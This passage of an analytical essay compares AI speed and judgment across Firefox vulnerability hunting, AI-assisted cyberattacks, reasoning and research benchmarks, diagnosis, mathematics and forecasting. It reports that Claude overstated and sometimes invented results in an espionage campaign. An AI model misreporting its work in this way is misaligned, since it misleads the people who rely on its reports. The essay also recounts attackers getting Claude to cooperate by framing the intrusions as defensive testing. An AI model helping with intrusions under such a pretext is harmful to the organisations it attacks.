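Mozilla's account is useful because its engineers had to examine and repair each flaw. According to Mozilla's totals, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Taking over the browser usually requires a chain of several flaws, so a high rating doesn't mean that one flaw would be enough.

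One of the flaws Mozilla describes was 15 years old, and another was 20. A third was in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. A fourth could be triggered by a very small test page containing a table with an extremely large number of rows, yet fuzzers had missed it for years.

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla says the last three groups below each made up roughly a third of 111 flaws.

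| How Mozilla learned of the flaw | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |

AI models therefore accounted for at least 340 of the fixes, about nine times as many as Mozilla's other internal methods did. This ratio exaggerates the models' lasting advantage because fuzzers had already found most of the flaws they could find in Firefox, while the models were searching much of its code for the first time. A fair comparison would use code that neither had examined, or be made after the models had also found most of the easy flaws.

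Mozilla credits the rise from 22 to 271 to better techniques as well as better models, so the rise doesn't measure the improvement in judgment between two models either. Its engineers built software that let the models test suspected flaws by running Firefox, then ran many copies in parallel, each searching a particular file. Earlier trials, in which GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla hasn't disclosed how many runs it made or what they cost, so outsiders can't work out how much the extra copies contributed.

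### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography would be an interesting case because mathematicians study the main methods for years before anyone relies on them, and trying random inputs achieves very little. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics of those methods, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

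The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. The models may have produced a new mathematical idea, or they may have tried thousands of unpromising ones faster than any research group could. Outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from judgment without knowing the number of attempts, the computation used and what help researchers gave.

Anthropic was more open about two earlier results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model spent about 60 hours on the HAWK research. That is fast for cryptographic research, but we can't tell from the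 duration alone how many lines of attack the model tried.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Real attackers have relied much more on AI's bandwidth. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to take part by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

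*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, puts the model's share of the operation at 80 to 90%. According to Anthropic, the model made thousands of requests at its busiest, at a sustained rate of several per second. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The attackers mostly used common security tools, so the new element was how much of the work ran without human involvement.

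The 80 to 90% refers to the amount of work, not its difficulty. A person who makes only a tenth of the decisions may still make the ones that matter most. The human share also limits how much faster the whole operation can go. If a model does a share f of the work s times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

With f = 0.9 and s = 100, the overall speedup is a factor of about 9. With f = 0.8 it is under 5, even though the model is still 100 times as fast at its part. These calculations treat Anthropic's percentages as shares of working time, which they may not be, but they show how a small amount of human work can remove most of the speedup.

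Claude also added to the human work. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so someone had to check the successes it reported before relying on them. In the flaw-hunting work, AddressSanitizer did the equivalent check automatically.

### Faster attacks without new methods

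A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were combining software that companies had developed to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that the change was in how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers could work.

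Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports further differences between AI tools and human attackers, nearly all of them in execution bandwidth. The NCSC considered the tools quicker, more exhaustive in their searches and faster to learn from failure, but thought they gave typical attackers no capability those attackers couldn't already obtain. The tools also generated a lot of conspicuous activity, which made them easy to detect.

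However, the right comparison depends on who is attacking. Johnson reports that, according to Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions to break into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The agent got in after 90 minutes by exploiting a familiar kind of flaw. A skilled professional could have made the same choices, but the attacker may not have been able to. An AI can therefore add judgment to an attack without having better judgment than experts.

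Japan's figures show a rise in incidents but don't identify the cause. Companies there must report personal data leaks to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, reports fewer than 200 incidents a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

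*Double Trouble* says only that many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, so the 830 reports may represent considerably fewer attacks. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, according to Xinhua.

Security companies disagree about how large the increase is. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some are struggling to keep up with attacks they attribute to AI, but others are not.

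### Why the evidence points in different directions

The discoveries in Firefox and OpenBSD suggest that models have gained a lot of judgment, while the reports of real attacks mostly describe speed and persistence. Both can be right because the tasks are different. Developers had already removed most of the easy flaws from Firefox, so finding another flaw took skill. A company that hasn't updated its software for two years may have dozens of well-known flaws, and an attacker needs only one of them to get in.

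Even advanced models use basic methods when those work. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The absence of new methods in real attacks is therefore weak evidence that the models couldn't have found any.

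The two groups also used different models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, while the attackers that the NCSC and CrowdStrike described often used older or cheaper open models.

Selective reporting widens the difference. Anthropic and Mozilla described some of the most interesting flaws they found, not the runs that found nothing. Reports of attacks have the opposite bias, because investigators see only the attacks that someone detects. To use invented numbers, suppose 90 of every 100 AI-assisted attacks are noisy and use known flaws, while 10 are quiet and use new ones. If defenders detect 80% of the noisy attacks and 10% of the quiet ones, they will see 72 noisy attacks and one quiet one. New flaws will appear in about 1% of the detected attacks, although attackers used them in 10% of all attacks.

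Anthropic could study the espionage campaign closely because the attackers were using its model. A group running an open model on its own computers would not have left Anthropic such a record. The NCSC sees a wider range of incidents, so its finding is better evidence about typical attacks, but neither source provides much evidence about the most careful attackers.

### Repair time

How much an attacker gains from speed depends on how long defenders take to repair their systems. A newly published fix often reveals where the flaw was, so attackers start preparing an attack while users start installing the fix. If an attack takes a days to prepare and a user takes r days to install the fix, that user is exposed for

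max(0, r − a) days.

| Time to install the fix | Attack ready in 20 days | Attack ready in 1 day | Attack ready in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days exposed | 29 days | almost 30 days |
| 2 days | none | 1 day | 47 hours |
| 12 hours | none | none | 11 hours |

If a user takes a month to patch, an attacker who cuts preparation time from 20 days to one nearly triples the exposure, but cutting it further to an hour adds only about 3%. If the user patches in 12 hours, the cut to one day gains the attacker nothing, and the cut to an hour makes the attack possible. As in a latency race, the attacker has to be faster than the other side. But a defender who loses may stay exposed for weeks, so the attacker doesn't need to compete over microseconds.

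The NCSC's advice follows the same reasoning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the agency told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

Hurried repairs also cause problems. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem to have come partly from organisations installing large numbers of fixes for AI-found flaws. The supply of fixes is also limited. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and most open-source projects have far fewer contributors. A project that receives 300 valid reports and can fix 30 a month needs ten months to clear them, and finding the next 300 sooner won't make its users safer. Anthropic normally waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details, but an attacker with a similar model might find the same flaw during that time.

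Cryptography takes especially long to repair because an organisation may have to replace it in every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving to post-quantum methods several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Under the old schedule, an attacker who needed two years to rediscover the weaknesses might still have had time to exploit them.

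Repair time also explains much of the disagreement about who benefits from AI. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, because they can remove flaws before releasing new code. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that attackers would gain more for now, because they can use AI more freely than defenders. In early November the agency's chief executive said that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks.

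Defenders can sometimes make speed irrelevant by removing a whole class of flaws. Human researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering certain shared objects, so Mozilla changed the design to lock those objects by default. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they found that the models had tried many times to escape this way and failed.

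## When speed gives no advantage, does AI still beat experts?

Researchers can remove the advantage of speed by changing the rules of a test. They can count moves or experiments instead of time, or ask which of two proposals is better. On tests like these, AI systems have beaten experts at choosing experiments and generalist doctors at diagnosis, but they have done worse than experts at judging research proposals. The tests usually didn't limit how much computation the AI could use, so they removed the advantage of acting faster but not the advantage of computing more.

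### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in general reasoning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting. The game waits between moves.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the score for a completed level is

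S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of moves the AI system made and h is the human baseline. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and at that point the foundation stops the run. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error expensive, and the limit of 1.15 keeps one clever shortcut from dominating the results. (The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115%, although the printed formula would allow 132%.)

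Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. A player can't score above 100% on any game, and the final score is the average over all games.

The baseline is an ordinary person, not an expert. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by number of moves and used someone near the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. It paid participants $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so some may have played less carefully than they could have. A score of 100% means playing about as efficiently as a typical first-time player who solves the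 game, though a system that needed half as many moves would also score 100%.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading models. Completing only the first level of every five-level game at the human baseline would have earned 6.7%, so the models were mostly failing the introductory levels.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% could mean that it used about 19% more moves than the baseline on every level, or that it matched people on most levels and failed some of the late ones.

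Changing the software around the model raised its score by almost 30 points, much as it did for GPT-5 in the penetration tests. The foundation had seen a more extreme case before the launch, when software from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that models could perceive the grid well enough, and that software built for known games didn't carry over to new ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disagrees about perception, arguing that it affects the scores more than planning does.

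Acting faster can't explain the rise since March, because a move counts the same however quickly the player makes it. Trying as many actions as possible doesn't work well either. The two best programs in a 2025 preview contest did this in the hope of stumbling on a win, and the better one scored 12.58%. Thinking time may explain some of the improvement. Reasoning and computation between moves aren't counted, so a model can compare many theories about the rules before it tests one. The human players typically spent seven or eight minutes on a whole game.

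### Choosing experiments with the same coder

*TasteVal* is closer to professional work, and its human contestants were experts. Jaffe and Sherburn, who built it, wrote eight AI research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each run, a Researcher, either a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The Researcher then chooses the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The Researcher's programming skill makes no difference, and only one experiment can run at a time.

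Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgment by a compute multiplier, which is the processor time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. Two runs rarely end with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare times at the lower final score. For example, if the expert and the model each use 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at a score the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They take the geometric mean over six runs per task, and then over tasks.

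Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to read up on the subject before they began. At least two attempted each task, and their best run was compared with the model's average run. This comparison favours the humans, so Opus 5.5 probably chooses experiments better than most such experts. But only about three people attempted each task, so their best run may fall well short of what the leading specialist in that subject could do. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have beaten the experts.

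A multiplier of 2.3 can reflect results that are only slightly better than an expert's. Suppose an expert's score rises quickly at first and then gains only 5% in the last 20 hours. A model that does slightly better at every stage could reach the expert's final score in half the time. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The multiplier matters more where experiments are the main expense, and the final score matters more where the result has to be excellent.

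Thinking was not counted against either side, but a model can do far more of it in 120 hours. Opus 5.0 chose experiments more efficiently when it reasoned for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that had to keep working during each experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This raised its efficiency by another 38%, though the interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. Some of Opus 5.5's lead over the experts may therefore come from thinking time. Higher spending does not explain the lead, since an average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

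The tasks also came with a fast, reliable score for checking solutions. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts always had scores and would presumably also have done worse without them, so we can't tell who would lead on problems with no clear measure of progress.

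The experts were better at recognising chance results. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither side was very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and it found no major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either.

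Models could still get much better at predicting how an experiment will turn out. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608 on the scale used. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds, and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The models' error is about halfway between these two figures. There are no comparable figures for the experts.

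### Can agreement with experts reveal better judgment than theirs?

In *TasteVal*, someone else has already chosen the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests an earlier decision, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can check the answer without doing the research, and perhaps not even then, so the standard is the preferences of experienced researchers. These researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

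The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Baig and colleagues estimated the 77% by taking a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher outside the original discussion and checking which proposal scored higher. When the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and almost all the models were within the range that chance could explain. Fable 5's margin of error is about ten points either way.

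Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If these pairs were among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, fewer than expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it.

A low score could in principle mean that a model sees further than the experts and disagrees where they are wrong. Suppose each expert picks the truly better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

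p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 77% implies that p, the chance that an expert picks the better proposal, is about 0.87. A perfect judge would agree with an expert only when the expert was right, which is about 87% of the time. On these assumptions, a score between 77% and 87% would suggest better judgment than the experts', while a score above 87% would require the model to predict some of their mistakes. Fable 5's score of 60% implies that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

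But experts in one field probably share some of their mistakes. Suppose they all preferred the worse proposal in the same 30% of pairs. They would always agree with one another, while a perfect judge would agree with them only 70% of the time and so look worse than any of them. Agreement with experts is therefore an unreliable way to detect judgment better than theirs, but it is still useful for finding weak judgment. Fable 5 disagreed with confident experts in 40% of cases that they considered fairly clear. Near-chance judgment explains this much more simply than Fable 5 being right in most of those disagreements.

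Scoring a model against later events, as in forecasting, avoids this problem. TastyBench, a small test from December 2025, asked models which of two published ideas for training language models later gained citations faster. A model could outperform experts on this test because experts don't supply the answers. The leading models of late 2025 all did badly. But the ranking covered only 38 papers, no experts took part, and citations depend on fame and fashion as well as quality. *TasteVal* also classifies the test as retrospective, since the papers already existed.

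Opus 5.5's success and Fable 5's failure are compatible. A Researcher in *TasteVal* who chooses a bad experiment finds out within hours and can try something else, whereas a model judging proposals gets one choice and no feedback. Baig and colleagues also tested older models. Participants in an online discussion of *TASTE* were unsure how well research judgment learned on problems with checkable answers would carry over to problems without them.

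### Diagnosis one question at a time

A diagnosis usually has a right answer, but the doctor has to decide which facts to collect. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians could consult reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) gives these rates of correct diagnosis:

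| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A simulated patient doesn't get worse while the doctor looks something up, so reacting quickly gives little advantage. Each side had to request its own information, and a doctor who misses the diagnosis because he ordered the wrong test has made an error of judgment. But MAI-DxO's lead would count as better judgment under the strict definition used here only if it held when both sides could ask the same number of questions and order the same number of tests.

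The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. Much of the 47-point gap on those cases may therefore come from the system's ability to draw on every specialty at once. Some of the journal's published cases may also have been in its training data. On the emergency cases the gap was 33 points, which is smaller but harder to dismiss because generalists treat such patients regularly. Even there, a physician in a real hospital could examine the patient and ask a colleague. The results are good evidence that the system diagnoses better than a generalist with reference books. A comparison with a team of specialists would better show how far it is ahead of the best human judgment.

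### Proofs and the attempts behind them

In mathematics, humans have had far more time than AI. Some of the problems that AI solved in 2026 had been open for decades, and a proof is equally valid however long it took to find. But it is unclear whether AI found better ideas or just made more attempts, since a proof checker such as Lean can pick out one valid proof from thousands of failures.

The share of AI's mathematical results that are counterexamples is an indirect clue to how much speed matters. A mathematician can refute a claim about every object of a given kind by finding one that breaks it, and a machine might find one by trying a huge number of candidates. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed in August that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples (Gowers (2026), *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). He warned that the category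 is hard to define. For example, Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, that amounts to finding one number N beyond which there are no exceptions, but nobody would call the result a counterexample.

Later results don't support the idea that AI depends on counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted results on the 300 open problems that papers mention most. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Brute search for odd objects therefore probably doesn't explain most of AI's success. Many parallel attempts could still explain it, because a company can run a model a thousand times on a general proof and publish the run that worked.

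OpenAI disclosed little about its attempts at first. When it announced ten results in August, it said the tokens cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The wording that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* could also mean $2,000 for all ten problems.

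In August, Gowers argued that AI couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because if it were, its speed would have produced a flood of results. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

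Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. It therefore made progress on 9.3% of them and fully solved about 6%. If the failures used as much computation as the successes, each published result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computation (3 × 4,000/372), including failed attempts. Leech and colleagues think the three-hour average rules out swarms of 10,000 agents like those behind some earlier results.

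A model that makes progress on nearly one in ten open problems, mostly with one agent each, must be choosing its lines of argument well. But execution bandwidth also contributed to the large number of results. No mathematician could attempt 4,000 problems across all of mathematics, and one with the same success rate who could try only 20 a year would get about two results a year.

Important details are still missing. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. One of the most important results, which narrows down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, came from a different procedure that Leech and colleagues suspect used far more computation. We also can't tell from a total for computation whether the model followed one line of argument or several in parallel. Nor do we know how much human help contributed. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic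 employee working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis itself in November, and his choices may have mattered a great deal.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided most of these issues in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the budget and the list of problems in advance. They chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem and no human guidance. The systems had to prove their answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The rate is lower than in OpenAI's release, but Bloom had selected the problems partly for difficulty, and OpenAI had used a different, internal model. No mathematicians took the same test. At the $119 an hour that *TasteVal* used for experts' time, $300 would buy about two and a half hours of work, and few people could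 settle an open Erdős problem in that time.

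## Where is human judgment already close to the limit?

In some fields the best experts may already make about as few mistakes as anyone could, and better AI judgment would add little there. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many important fields are like this. Their argument has four steps:

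1. Human abilities have important limits, and the main one is speed.
2. Chess rewards fast calculation, so machines play it far better than people. Someone working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves.
3. Most real tasks need neither fast reactions nor long calculations at high speed. In the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.
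4. In many other tasks much of the error is due to chance, and trained people are already close to the limit that chance sets.

They concluded that AI will leave people far behind in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

The fourth step needs its own evidence, because a task can be slow and still leave a lot of room to improve on human judgment. A proof involves no chance and mathematicians can spend decades on it, yet AI has solved problems they couldn't. Predicting a protein's shape doesn't depend on speed either, and accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The second step is also only partly right, since strong grandmasters with two hours to think still seem to be about a knight worse than Leela playing at blitz speed.

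Narayanan and Kapoor thought people were near the limit in two fields. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they compared AI particularly with teams, especially teams that use simple automated tools, so a program that beats one expert working alone doesn't refute their prediction. They said they weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or impatience.

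### Chance and the Brier score

Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the noise ceiling, although on this scale it is the lowest expected score anyone can achieve, and (f − p)² is the avoidable error. If the true chance is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 expects 0.21 + 0.1² = 0.22.

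A difference of 0.01 in expected Brier score can be useful. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, and one who knows the true chance can reduce that to 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.22, which misses a quarter of the possible improvement. If a betting market's price also implies a 60% chance, a contract that pays £1 if the event happens will sell for 60p. The contract is worth 70p on average, so a buyer who knows the true chance expects a 17% profit.

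Luck can easily hide a difference of this size. The perfect forecaster's score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. Over 50 such independent questions, the perfect forecaster would have the worse score about 22% of the time. The expected difference would reach two standard errors only after about 340 questions.

Nobody can look up the true chance of an election result, because each election happens only once. Researchers can check calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, but good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster is near the limit. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated and has a mean squared error of 0.25. Another forecaster with better information, who says 0.9 for half the events and 0.1 for the rest, can also be perfectly calibrated,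 with an error of only 0.09. The first forecaster might have attributed all of the 0.25 to chance. How much error is irreducible therefore depends on what information a forecaster could have obtained.

Disagreement between forecasters can show that there is room for improvement even when the true chance of an event is unknown. For any two forecasts f₁ and f₂, the Brier score of their average is the average of their scores minus (f₁ − f₂)²/4, and lower scores are better. If one forecaster says 0.6 and another says 0.8 about an event with a true chance of 0.7, each has an expected score of 0.22, while their average has an expected score of 0.21. If the best people and the best programs have equal scores but often differ by 20 percentage points, they can't both be at the limit.

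### AI against superforecasters on ForecastBench

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of people who predict world events unusually well, known as superforecasters. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often concern one-off events.

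In April 2026, superforecasters were still clearly ahead on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives the superforecasters' Brier score as roughly 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. Luck aside, the best achievable score on those questions can't be worse than the superforecasters' 0.039. The AI system therefore had at least 0.02 of avoidable error, equivalent to every forecast being about 14 percentage points from the true probability.

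By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute thought the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

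However, the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024 and on different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard each set of questions was, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but its criticisms of ForecastBench are directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question, while the company normally assigns at least 16 and lets them revise their forecasts as news arrives. ForecastBench therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can match people working under good conditions.

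Averaging favoured the humans, though. A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post pointed out that it compared a single AI forecast with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

Some AI entries were also given the current market price. When researchers included it in the question, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the price, and 26 of the 122 were identical to it. An entry can score well by copying the price, without exercising judgment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they were given. By 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had reliably done better after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. Cassi's system and the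 superforecasters' median came closest.

A market price combines many people's opinions, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a human team. Both people and machines failed to beat it, as one would expect near the noise ceiling. But they may all have lacked the same information, or a small advantage may have been too hard to detect.

### The 2026 tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by having people and AI forecasting programs, called bots, answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the table, zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

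| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals have led every time, but their last two leads were too small to rule out luck. The summer result has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. That is precise enough to show that the bots have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but not who is better now. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

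The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots but has only about 50 questions a season. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August a different bot was leading the summer contest, and Preseen's best entry had been in 40th place earlier in the season. With so few questions, such a change in rank could easily be luck. Alexander's best guess in July was that bots were very slightly better than the top people in finance and very slightly worse at everything else.

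A tie between the bots and the professionals can mean that both have reached the noise ceiling, or that the bots are about to overtake. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to distinguish between these explanations. If much better models keep tying with the professionals over the next few years, the ceiling will become the more likely explanation.

### How much comes from reading more and averaging?

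Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he attributes AI's success mainly to speed and capacity. An AI system can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville argues that people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, and that AI can do the analysis.

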